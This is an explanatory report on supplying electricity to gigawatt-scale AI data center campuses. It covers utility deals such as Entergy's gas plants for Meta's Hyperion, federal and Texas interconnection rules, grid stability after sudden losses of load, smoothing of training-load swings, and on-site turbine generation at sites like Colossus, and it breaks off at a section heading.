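On March 27, 2026, Entergy and Meta announced an agreement for seven more gas plants with a combined capacity of more than 5.2 GW. This brings the total to ten plants, which would together have about 7.5 GW of capacity, cost nearly $11 billion and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%, according to *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026). Entergy says the expansion also includes about 240 miles of 500 kV lines, batteries at three locations and higher output from nuclear plants.

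The added plants would enter service in the early 2030s and could let the Hyperion site grow to 5 GW, according to T&D World's *Entergy Boosts Four-Year Capex Plan by $14B on Back of Meta Deal*. On that schedule, the first 2 GW would take about three years from announcement to operation, and the next 3 GW several years more.

Arbaje (2026) wrote in *Meta hides data center info* that the ten plants could cover New Orleans's peak demand six times over, which implies a city peak of about 1.26 GW. The campus would draw about four times that peak, or 5 GW, according to *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) by IEEFA, an energy research institute critical of the plan. Entergy would therefore build about 1.5 GW of gas capacity for every gigawatt of demand at Hyperion. Some of the excess would cover breakdowns and maintenance. Part of it may also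 serve other customers' growth, since Entergy says the investment supports "broader energy system needs".

**Who carries the risk**

The contract for the first three plants lasts 15 years, although gas plants commonly run for decades. Meta's minimum payments over those years are supposed to cover the plants' full cost. If Meta leaves early, the termination fee will not cover the whole project, because Entergy and the commission's staff could not get Meta to agree to a fee that would. The contract is with a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC, though Entergy says a guarantee from the parent company protects customers. S&P Global reported that a group of about 28 large industrial companies opposed the original plan as too risky for existing customers.

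All ten plants would come with payment terms of 15 to 20 years, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Entergy now wants to buy another plant, and a consultant to the commission found that this purchase might cost ratepayers money in the short term. Entergy replied that no single customer was the reason for the purchase.

Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that one of the approved plants is already over its original budget. Residents had complained in 2025 that the settlement did not cap construction costs.

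**The dispute over the second approval**

Entergy filed its application for the seven plants in April 2026, under a fast-track procedure that the Louisiana Public Service Commission calls the Lightning Initiative. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, which represents consumers, asked for internal documents from Meta. In July, an administrative judge partly granted the request and ordered Meta to provide evidence of the campus's expected electricity demand, investment and jobs (Louisiana Public Service Commission transcript, 2026).

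According to Arbaje, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Meta appealed the judge's order and the commission overturned it in August. Outside groups have therefore not been able to check the demand forecast behind Entergy's request for 5.2 GW against Meta's own analysis.

The commission's independence is also in question. Hawkins (2026) found in *Tracked changes* that Hand, the Entergy executive, wrote or edited motions for commissioners that supported Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. In November, landowners along the planned power lines sued the commission over its accelerated approvals. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines* that the landowners say Entergy is threatening to use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use in return for compensation.

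The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Hawkins (2026) reported on December 2 in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that groups in Louisiana had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted its fast track without telling the public. The three plants for the first phase already have approval, so a delay would mainly affect the campus's growth in the 2030s.

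### Federal rules are still proposals

A data center's grid connection involves both federal and state regulators. FERC oversees the interstate transmission grid, while states oversee the utilities that sell electricity to customers. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to regulate how large loads connect directly to the transmission grid. Under the proposal, which covered sites of 20 MW and above, grid operators would study loads and generators together, and each new load would pay for all the grid upgrades it required, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case.

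FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each had to defend its existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days, and explain within 30 days how its region would have enough generation. The orders cover how operators study large loads, who pays for upgrades, and what service to offer customers that can reduce their demand. In the order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kV. That definition excludes loads that share a connection with a generator, which FERC is handling in a separate case.

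The orders did not change any rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. Five operators proposed extensive changes, and their plans differ by region, according to Patel (2026) in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. PJM offered the one-year joint study, while others focused on flexible loads, clearer costs or rules for customers that bring their own generation. Developers can't rely on these changes until FERC accepts them. The June order asks PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements, so the new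 rules should mainly affect later projects.

### PJM's attempt to ration capacity

PJM had already begun its own accelerated consultation in August 2025 on how to connect large loads without running short of generation. Three months of meetings produced 12 proposals, but none won a supermajority in an advisory vote, so PJM's board wrote its own plan in January 2026, according to PJM.

PJM's board wanted to connect loads that lacked matching new generation only if PJM could cut their supply when capacity ran short. Customers that brought new capacity would be exempt from these cuts. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, finding that the rules for cutting supply intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM could still study how a campus would affect the grid, but it could not use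 its proposed rule for rationing scarce generation among customers.

PJM has had more success with rules for power plants. It proposed a fast track for up to ten connection requests a year from large new or expanded plants (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026). In July, PJM (2026) noted that FERC had accepted the proposal and had also let the owners of closing plants transfer their connection rights to replacements. Reusing a connection can avoid some of the wait for grid upgrades, though the owner still has to build the new plant.

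### Texas can order large loads to cut back

ERCOT's grid is almost entirely within Texas and largely outside FERC's authority, so the state could set its own rules. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. It discourages speculative requests by charging at least $100,000 for the initial study and by requiring proof of site control and a financial commitment. Applicants must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could replace the one under study.

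The law also gives ERCOT some control over demand in an emergency. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets ERCOT cut them off when it has to impose blackouts. Before resorting to blackouts, ERCOT can order some sites with backup generators to run them or reduce demand. A separate program will pay large customers that volunteer to cut back. A company that wants to put a large load beside an existing power plant needs the state regulator's approval, because the arrangement could take capacity away from other customers.

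These powers help ERCOT connect campuses before it has enough power plants for the worst hours of the year. They also mean a grid connection in Texas doesn't guarantee firm power, which is available at all hours apart from rare outages.

### How much could connect by cutting demand for a few hours?

Power systems have to meet peak demand, so many plants stand idle or run at part load for most of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025), estimates how much new load this spare capacity could serve if the new customers used less power at peak times.

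The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional power systems, which together cover about 95% of peak US demand. It treated each system's highest summer and winter demand in the data as the most that the system could serve in that season. It then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the seasonal maximum, the new load had to cut its use by the excess. The study increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new load could have used in a year without them.

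| Energy given up per year | New load that could connect | Hours with some reduction | Average length of a reduction | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 26% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 25% |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the others. A limit of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown in an 8,760-hour year. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about a quarter of the load.

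The study assumes that a system able to meet its record peak can supply the same amount in any other hour of the season. In practice, operators schedule maintenance for mild weather, when they expect low demand, and wind and solar output varies. The study also leaves out transmission limits. A system with 10 GW of spare generation might still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular substation. Norris and colleagues presented their figures as a first estimate of the potential and left detailed planning to studies of individual systems.

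The 76 GW also has to cover all new demand, including factories and electric cars. In PJM, the study found room for about 18 GW if new loads gave up 0.5% of their energy. That is well below the 30 GW of data center growth that PJM expects by 2030, so PJM would need new plants even under the study's favorable assumptions.

Some cuts could also last much longer than the average. Batteries or a short slowdown in computing can cover a two-hour cut, but a severe winter storm can keep demand high for days. The campus would then need enough backup generation to run for that long, or its owner would have to leave many of the chips idle.

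AI computing can technically slow down to use less power. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia GPUs by 25% for three hours, which is about as deep a cut as the Duke figures imply. A cluster that size draws far less than a megawatt, so the trial provides little evidence about coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips.

Cutting power use for a few hours should cost a campus much less than waiting for the grid. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. Leaving 0.25% of that unused would waste about $13 million, whereas a year's delay would postpone all of the campus's revenue. A cut could cost more if it interrupted a training run or breached a contract with a customer. Data center companies still objected when PJM suggested in August 2025 that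 some large loads should have to accept cuts, and PJM withdrew the mandatory version.

A flexible connection can also relax the N-1 limit. If the owner of the campus with two 2.6 GW lines agreed to drop to 2.6 GW immediately after one line failed, the campus could use more than that while both were working. It would need controls that act within seconds or less, and enough backup power to keep critical equipment running until the line returned. The Southwest Power Pool has FERC's approval for a conditional service that offers large loads earlier access if they accept interruptions.

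## Can a grid survive the sudden loss or rapid swings of a gigawatt load?

A grid that supplies a gigawatt to one campus must also be able to handle suddenly losing that load. Large grids have survived bigger losses. In July 2026, data centers in northern Virginia stopped drawing about 3.8 GW without warning, and the grid kept running without serious problems. ERCOT, which operates the smaller Texas grid, treats a sudden loss above 3.2 GW as a threat to the whole system. AI training adds a separate problem because it can make a campus's demand rise and fall every few seconds, even when nothing has failed.

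### Why supply and demand must match every second

Power lines store almost no energy, so power plants must produce what customers use at every moment. North American generators turn in step with an alternating current of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large load disappears, the turbines are still pushing as hard as before but against less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises. When a power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls.

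The heavy rotating parts of generators resist these changes. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains that this resistance, called inertia, depends on the energy stored in the rotating machines. In the first moments:

change in frequency per second = 30 Hz × power imbalance ÷ stored energy

Kang (2025) used about 174 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy for a low-inertia case in Texas in *Status Update*. In that case, losing 1 GW of load would raise the frequency by 30 × 1 ÷ 174, or 0.17 Hz, in the first second. Power plants and batteries respond automatically and stop the rise within seconds. If they respond too weakly, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn a surplus of power into a shortage and spread the failure.

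Voltage rises too, mostly near the lost load. A lightly loaded line loses less voltage along its length, so more reaches the far end. Capacitors that the utility switched on to support a heavy load raise the voltage further.

Grid operators have long prepared for the loss of a large power plant, and small losses are routine. On November 26, 2026, Texas lost 648 MW of generation and the frequency dipped to 59.969 Hz (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT holds enough reserve to keep the frequency above 59.4 Hz after losing 2,805 MW of generation, according to Du and Rao in *Stability Impacts of Providing Frequency Response from IBRs in Lower Inertia Regions*. At 59.3 Hz, relays start disconnecting customers.

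Losing a gigawatt of load therefore creates an imbalance well within the size that Texas plans for, but in the opposite direction from a power plant failure. The reserves for a failed plant are mainly generators that can raise their output, whereas a loss of load requires generators to lower theirs, and at night many already run close to their minimum. Power plants also tend to fail one at a time, while a single short circuit can make dozens of data centers disconnect together.

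### The Virginia event of July 2024

The best-documented case began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in an area with many data centers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, described the event in its *Incident Review*.

The failed arrester caused a short circuit, and breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Because most short circuits on power lines are brief, the equipment is designed to reconnect the line automatically, and it tried three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each one lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked correctly every time.

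Data centers have batteries to carry them through voltage dips. In most designs, the batteries take over for an instant and then return the load to the grid. But many of the sites also had a control that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centers. The utility's equipment didn't disconnect any of it.

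Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. NERC judged that neither had reached a dangerous level. It advised utilities to obtain realistic computer models of large loads, study how much load a fault could disconnect and reconsider how often lines try to reconnect. It also wanted agreements on how quickly sites may resume drawing power, because 1,500 MW returning all at once would disturb the grid again.

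In December 2022, a long-lasting fault in west Texas cut a similar amount of demand, about 1,560 MW, much of it from oil and gas facilities, and the frequency rose to 60.235 Hz (Gravois, *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, 2025). The rise was five times that in Virginia, which belongs to a synchronized grid covering most of eastern North America. The same campus is therefore a bigger risk in Texas than in Virginia or Louisiana.

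**The larger event of July 2026**

Virginia's data centers did the same thing on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The voltage then rose so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of about 3.8 GW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The voltage rise is the more worrying part, because one group of sites can push others off the grid this way even when the frequency is under control.

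### How much load can Texas lose at once?

ERCOT's current working limit for a sudden loss of load is 3,200 MW. An earlier figure of about 2,600 MW still appears in many reports. ERCOT's June notice, *Large Load Survey and Request for Information of Voltage Ride-Through Capabilities* (2025), described that figure as the largest loss that would keep the grid's frequency within its limit under certain conditions. The frequency limit is 60.4 Hz, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025).

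ERCOT calculated the 2,600 MW threshold by simulating losses of load under the grid conditions of 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the moment in its records when generators and batteries had the least room to reduce their output. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) shows that this method was cautious, because the simulation left out everything built since that night, including new batteries. It also assumed that none of the lost load would come back, although many data centers return within seconds. ERCOT then studied more conditions, and by December 2025 its threshold had risen to 3,200 MW.

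If a grid with 174 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy lost 3,200 MW of load, its frequency would rise by 0.55 Hz per second. The frequency would reach 60.4 Hz in about 0.7 seconds if nothing responded, so only automatic equipment can act in time. ERCOT considered paying for a new reserve that would cut surplus power very quickly, but its *System Operations Update* (2026) concluded that this would raise the limit only marginally. If the reserve had a simple design, more than 1,200 MW of it could overcorrect a smaller event and push the frequency below 60 Hz.

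The limit is not yet a formal planning rule. ERCOT's *Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2024) originally proposed 1,000 MW. *PGRR Comments*, by ERCOT engineer Fred Huang (2026), raised that to 3,200 MW. Under his draft, planners would first look for grid improvements costing less than $200 million. If those were not enough, ERCOT could restrict how much load connects or cut its supply during operation. A committee recommended an amended version on November 18, 2026, and ERCOT's board has yet to vote on it.

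### What the limit means for one campus

A campus can drop off the grid in two ways, and splitting it into separate blocks helps with only one of them.

Sometimes the grid's own protection cuts the campus off by disconnecting a faulty line or substation that was its only supply. Under a Texas rule described in Huang (2026), *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, projects submitted for study since June 2025 may not lose more than 1,000 MW in this way from a single event. A 3 GW campus therefore needs at least three blocks with separate connections. The rule counts the loss of two circuits on the same towers as one event, so the blocks also need separate routes. These requirements add substations and land, but they don't limit the campus's total load.

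In Virginia the sites disconnected themselves because the voltage dipped. A short circuit on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage for many miles around, so the voltage drops by almost the same amount at every block of a campus at the same moment. Separate breakers and transformers don't prevent this. If all the blocks have the same sensitive equipment, they all disconnect at the same time.

In Texas, a campus with this weakness would be limited to drawing 3,200 MW. That supports about 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power, depending on cooling, which is similar to or slightly more than Fairwater Wisconsin's projected size in 2028. Some data centers planned in Texas could use more than 4,000 MW, according to E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages*. In practice, the limit for one campus would be lower than 3,200 MW, because all the sensitive loads that one fault can reach share that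 total.

Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated faults at 147 points on the ERCOT grid with every large load at its full approved capacity. The study found four areas where a single fault could remove between 5.4 and 6.0 GW of load. The large loads in each area together still draw less than 3.2 GW. If any area's loads reach that level, ERCOT may restrict their demand, according to *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (ERCOT, 2026).

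Splitting a robust campus into smaller blocks can still allow more sensitive load nearby. Under a preliminary method that Cheng describes, ERCOT would subtract from the limit any robust load under 1,000 MW that the fault itself cuts off. Nearby sensitive loads could total only 2,400 MW if a fault isolated an 800 MW block, compared with 2,800 MW if the blocks were 400 MW.

### Rules that require sites to stay connected

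The main remedy is ride-through, the ability of a load to stay connected during a brief disturbance. *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (Rehman, Danielson and Kang, 2025) found it far more effective than adding equipment to the grid. Huang reports that for some faults, grid upgrades made almost no difference "even with absurd amounts of added devices".

Texas adopted ride-through rules for large computing loads in July 2026, and they took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how long a site must stay connected at each voltage, measured where the site joins the grid.

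| Voltage (% of normal) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90–110 | Continuous |
| 80 to below 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to below 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to below 50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 | 0.15 seconds |

A site must also stay on indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for almost five minutes when it is somewhat outside that range. The site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering, or within half a second if it switched to its own batteries during the dip.

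The rules also ban the control that caused most of the loss in Virginia, which disconnects a site merely because it has counted several dips. If a site's equipment can't work without such a control, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 event had six in 82 seconds, all shorter than the limits in the table, so a site that met the Texas rules would have stayed connected.

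Kang tested the requirements in a simulation of more than 30 critical faults, and every load with the required capability stayed on. The simulation assumed that the equipment would work as specified, so real sites may do worse. Staying connected is not enough, because a connected load can still stop drawing power from the grid. One fault briefly removed 7,251 MW of demand when loads stopped drawing current at 80% of normal voltage, compared with 3,100 MW when they kept drawing until the voltage fell to 50%. Sites that complete their connection requirements after January 1, 2028 will therefore have to keep drawing some grid power until the voltage falls to 50%, or switch to batteries and return quickly. Sites that complete them earlier must do so only if their equipment allows it.

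Industrial customers and cryptocurrency miners opposed the rules, arguing that ERCOT had no legal authority over electricity customers and that some sites would need to redesign or replace equipment. ERCOT responded in Bigbee (2026), *NOGRR Comments*, that its duty to keep the grid reliable covered any source of risk. It added that sites already operating by November 14, 2025 are exempt, as are many with signed contracts and completed studies by that date. A site loses its exemption if its owner later makes a large enough change.

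The load-loss limit still matters because most existing computing loads in Texas are exempt from the new rules, and ERCOT can only manage the risk by restricting how much power they draw. By April 2026, developers had requested connection studies for more than 375 GW of computing load, over four times the state's record demand. Most of it will never be built, but the new rules will cover almost all of what is.

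No comparable federal rule exists yet. On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect ride-through requirements until a later phase, in 2027. According to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, a NERC draft recommends using the Texas rules as the starting point.

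### Why training makes power rise and fall

A campus can disturb the grid even if it never disconnects. Chips use much more power when calculating than when waiting for data, so when all the chips in a training run pause to exchange results, the whole cluster's demand falls, then rises again with the next step. A step that takes two seconds produces a swing at 0.5 Hz, along with weaker ripples at higher frequencies. Power also drops sharply when a job crashes or pauses to save its progress.

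The swings grow with the number of chips. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its data center's power fluctuated by tens of megawatts during training on up to 16,000 H100s, a small fraction of the chips at today's largest campuses. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia used data from real training in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) and warned that the frequency of the swings could be a bigger problem than their size.

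The reason is resonance. Pushing a swing has the greatest effect when the pushes match its rhythm, and grids and generators have natural frequencies too. Groups of distant power plants can oscillate against each other at well below 1 Hz. The long steel shaft between a turbine and its generator can twist back and forth many times a second. Repeated load changes at the shaft's natural frequency can wear it out even if each change is small. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*, warn that unrestricted variation could cause "catastrophic generator damage".

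*ERCOT Large Load* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) describes a fast oscillation of this kind in Texas, where the power drawn by one large load swung by about 50 MW, 23 times a second. The cause is uncertain, but each cycle lasted only 43 milliseconds, much less than a typical training step, so the power electronics may have been responsible. Power lines between a load and a generator weaken such oscillations, but a power plant beside the campus gets their full force, so smoothing is more important when generation is on site.

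### Ways to smooth the load

Electranix's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines to Large Load Subsynchronous Active Power* (2025), a study for ERCOT, lists storage, hardware and software as ways to smooth demand. To see how they differ, suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW for 1.6 seconds while its chips calculate, then 500 MW for 0.4 seconds while they exchange data. Its average draw is 900 MW.

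Software can fill the pauses by having the chips run pointless calculations. That keeps demand at 1,000 MW but wastes 100 MW on average, which costs about $44 million a year at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. Software can also cap the chips' power while they calculate, which wastes less electricity but slows the training.

Storage can instead charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips calculate. To hold demand at 900 MW, it has to absorb 400 MW for 0.4 seconds:

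400 MW × 0.4 s = 160 megajoules, or about 44 kilowatt-hours

That is roughly 6 watt-hours for each of about 7,000 racks, less than a phone battery holds. If the storage loses 10% of the energy passing through it, it wastes about 8 MW. But it must charge and discharge every two seconds for years, which suits capacitors better than ordinary batteries.

Synchronous condensers are large spinning machines, like generators without a turbine. They support the voltage and add inertia, but they are poor at smoothing power swings. A machine that stores 1,000 megajoules releases only about 2 megajoules when its speed falls by 0.1%, and smoothing the swings in the example takes 160 megajoules.

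| Remedy | Response | Main cost | Energy wasted in the example | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that fills pauses | Milliseconds, if it anticipates them | Electricity and chip wear | 100 MW | Can slow the drop when a job ends |
| Storage in racks | Milliseconds or less | Extra parts in every rack | About 8 MW | Carries chips through short voltage dips |
| Large batteries | Tens of milliseconds | About $300 million per GW, for one hour of storage at an assumed $300 per kilowatt-hour | About 8 MW | Can replace lost demand by charging |
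| Synchronous condensers | Immediate | Large machines on the grid | 1–2% of the machine's rating | Support voltage, add inertia |

Choukse and colleagues recommended combining software, chip hardware and storage. Racks can handle fast, small cycles, and large batteries like those at Colossus can handle slower, bigger changes.

Rules on load swings are less advanced than rules on ride-through. American Transmission Company, which owns much of Wisconsin's high-voltage grid, already limits swings, according to Electranix. ERCOT is still preparing a requirement, and *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) sets out three options for it.

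### Does stability cap the size of a site?

For a new campus with good ride-through and smoothing, keeping the grid stable mostly adds cost. At the price assumed in the table, a gigawatt of batteries would cost about 1% as much as a gigawatt campus's servers and network equipment. Some of those batteries would be there anyway, since data centers already have them for outages. For an older site that can't ride through a voltage dip, the limit on lost load caps how much power the site can draw until the owner replaces or reprograms its equipment.

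Very large sites also have a risk that ride-through rules don't cover. Suppose one training job occupies a campus with 4 GW of IT power, and a crash cuts the computers' draw by three quarters. The grid would lose 3 GW with no fault and no voltage dip, almost as much as Texas can tolerate. To spread that drop evenly over a minute, batteries would have to absorb:

½ × 3 GW × 60 s = 90 gigajoules, or 25 megawatt-hours

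That is a modest amount of energy, but the batteries would need to absorb 3 GW at the start. With one hour of storage, they would cost about $900 million, still around 1% of the price of the servers and network equipment. The owner could also divide the campus among several jobs, or program the chips to reduce their power gradually after a crash.

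## Can a campus generate its own power?

A campus can generate all its own power. Colossus 2, the largest campus, had no grid supply when Cleanview described it in May 2026, and ran entirely on gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Behind-the-meter power, which is supplied on the customer's side of the utility meter, lets an owner start before the grid is ready. But the owner then has to do the work of a utility, including finding fuel, keeping spare generators and getting an air pollution permit.

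### Choosing the machines

Most on-site plants at AI campuses use natural gas. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. Simple-cycle plants release the exhaust, while combined-cycle plants use its heat to make steam for a second turbine, which can make them about 1.5 times as efficient, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators, and some are small enough to travel by truck. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like a ship's engine. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little smog-forming pollution.

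| Technology | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Wait for new equipment | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbines | 300–800 MW | 55–63% | Up to 7 years | $1.4–2.8 billion |
| Simple-cycle and aeroderivative turbines | 15–60 MW | 35–42% | 2–4 years, or months if rented | $1–2 billion |
| Reciprocating engines | 2–20 MW | 40–50% | 2–3 years | $1.5–2.5 billion |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | 50–60% | About 1 year | $3–4 billion |
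| Solar with batteries | Any size | No fuel | 1–3 years | About $9 billion |
| Nuclear reactors | 50–300 MW (small), over 1,000 MW (large) | About 33% | 10 years or more | Over $10 billion |

The seven-year wait comes from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The other waits and most of the costs are rough estimates, because manufacturers negotiate prices and delivery dates privately and both change quickly.

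Because of these waits, AI companies have bought equipment that utilities would consider inefficient. The three main makers of combined-cycle turbines lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and Cleanview reports that they decided not to expand production much this time. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines instead. As others did the same, the wait for those turbines grew too, and developers turned to ship engines and fuel cells.

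Solar power avoids the queue for turbines but needs a lot of land. Panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a constant 1 GW needs about 4 GW of panels. Batteries must also power the site for the roughly 16 hours a day without useful sun, which requires 16 gigawatt-hours of storage. At assumed prices of $1 billion per gigawatt of panels and $300 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the panels would cost $4 billion and the batteries $4.8 billion, for a total of $8.8 billion. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, 27 times the area of Stargate Abilene. A few consecutive cloudy days would still drain the batteries, so the site would also need gas generators or a grid connection.

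A nuclear reactor runs day and night without a gas pipeline, but recent American reactors have taken a decade or more to build. Small reactors made largely in factories might be quicker to build, though no AI campus runs on one yet.

### How many spare turbines does an isolated site need?

Supplying 1 GW takes 29 running turbines of 35 MW each, since 28 would produce only 980 MW. A site without a grid connection also needs spares, because some turbines will always be broken or under maintenance.

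Suppose that each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the site owns n turbines, the chance that exactly k are out at a given moment is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The site falls short of 1 GW whenever more turbines are out than it has spares. Adding up those chances gives:

| Spares | Installed capacity | Share of time below 1 GW | Hours per year |
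|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,015 MW | 77% | 6,780 |
| 2 | 1,085 MW | 20% | 1,760 |
| 4 | 1,155 MW | 2.3% | 200 |
| 6 | 1,225 MW | 0.15% | 13 |
| 7 | 1,260 MW | 0.03% | 3 |
| 8 | 1,295 MW | 0.007% | 0.6 |

To have full power 99.99% of the time, the site needs eight spares, or about 30% more capacity than it uses. If each turbine is out 10% of the time, the site needs 13 spares.

Larger generators need more spare capacity. Two 500 MW units would carry the load, but reaching 99.99% availability would take three spares, for a total of 2,500 MW. With engines of just under 4 MW, about 12% extra capacity would be enough. An isolated campus therefore loses part of the advantage of large, efficient turbines, whereas a utility can share its spare plants among millions of customers.

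The spares must also respond quickly. When a turbine fails on a small isolated system, the frequency starts to fall immediately, but a cold spare takes minutes to start. To cover the gap, operators can keep extra turbines running at part load or use batteries. Covering the output of one 35 MW turbine for ten minutes takes only about 6 MWh of storage.

Hot weather raises the number of turbines needed, because warm air is thinner and reduces their output. If each produced 10% less on a summer afternoon, the site would need 32 running instead of 29. If the campus could cut its demand by 9% in an emergency by reducing computing, it could manage with 26 turbines at those times and would need three fewer spares.

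The calculation assumes that turbines fail one at a time. But a fault in shared controls or a loss of gas can stop all of them at once, including the spares.

### The pipeline is a single point of failure

A campus that draws 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day. To generate that, simple-cycle turbines with 38% efficiency need 24 ÷ 0.38 = 63 gigawatt-hours of heat, or about 6 million cubic meters of gas. That is more gas than a million American homes use on an average day. A combined-cycle plant would need about 4 million cubic meters.

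Ordinary local gas lines can't supply a gigawatt plant, so the developer usually has to build near a large transmission pipeline or pay for a new branch. The pipeline also needs unsold capacity. Its operator may sell some capacity on interruptible terms, but customers on those terms lose their supply first in a cold spell, when homes need more heating. An isolated campus therefore needs a firm contract, which doesn't allow such interruptions.

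Storing enough fuel on site is difficult. To replace one day's gas with diesel, the campus would need about 6 million liters, or around 200 tanker truckloads.

The fuel supply at Colossus 2 is unclear. Cleanview says only a small domestic gas line serves the site, but the 1.3 GW of turbines there in May would have burned nearly 8 million cubic meters a day at full output.

### Colossus 1 used turbines until the grid was ready

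*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The company saved time by moving into an empty Electrolux factory in Memphis. Utilities had told xAI that a grid supply for the cluster would take years, so it brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024. The first chips were running by September.

The grid supply came in stages. In January 2025, the head of the Memphis utility told the city council that even the first 150 MW required a new substation, which xAI was paying for. A request for another 150 MW was still under review, and he called the limit on further expansion "a physics problem, not a political problem" (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty ‘Colossus’*). By May the site was receiving the first 150 MW, so the turbines had brought that part of the supply forward by about eight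 months at most. Cleanview later concluded from satellite images that a second substation had raised the total to 300 MW.

The company had applied in early 2025 for a permit to run 15 permanent turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then flew over the site and found 35 turbines. It threatened to sue, but the county health department approved the permit for 15, according to Scientific American. Most of the temporary turbines were later removed. By May 2026, 12 turbines remained, with a capacity of about 198 MW. Together with the grid, that gives about 500 MW, just enough for the site's 340 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

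Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container, provide short-term backup and smooth the load. Cleanview reports 168 units with 324 MW at Colossus 1 in May 2025, but 119 units with roughly 120 MW in later satellite images. These figures imply different power ratings per battery, so neither is a reliable guide to how much power the batteries can deliver.

### Colossus 2 and the plant across the state line

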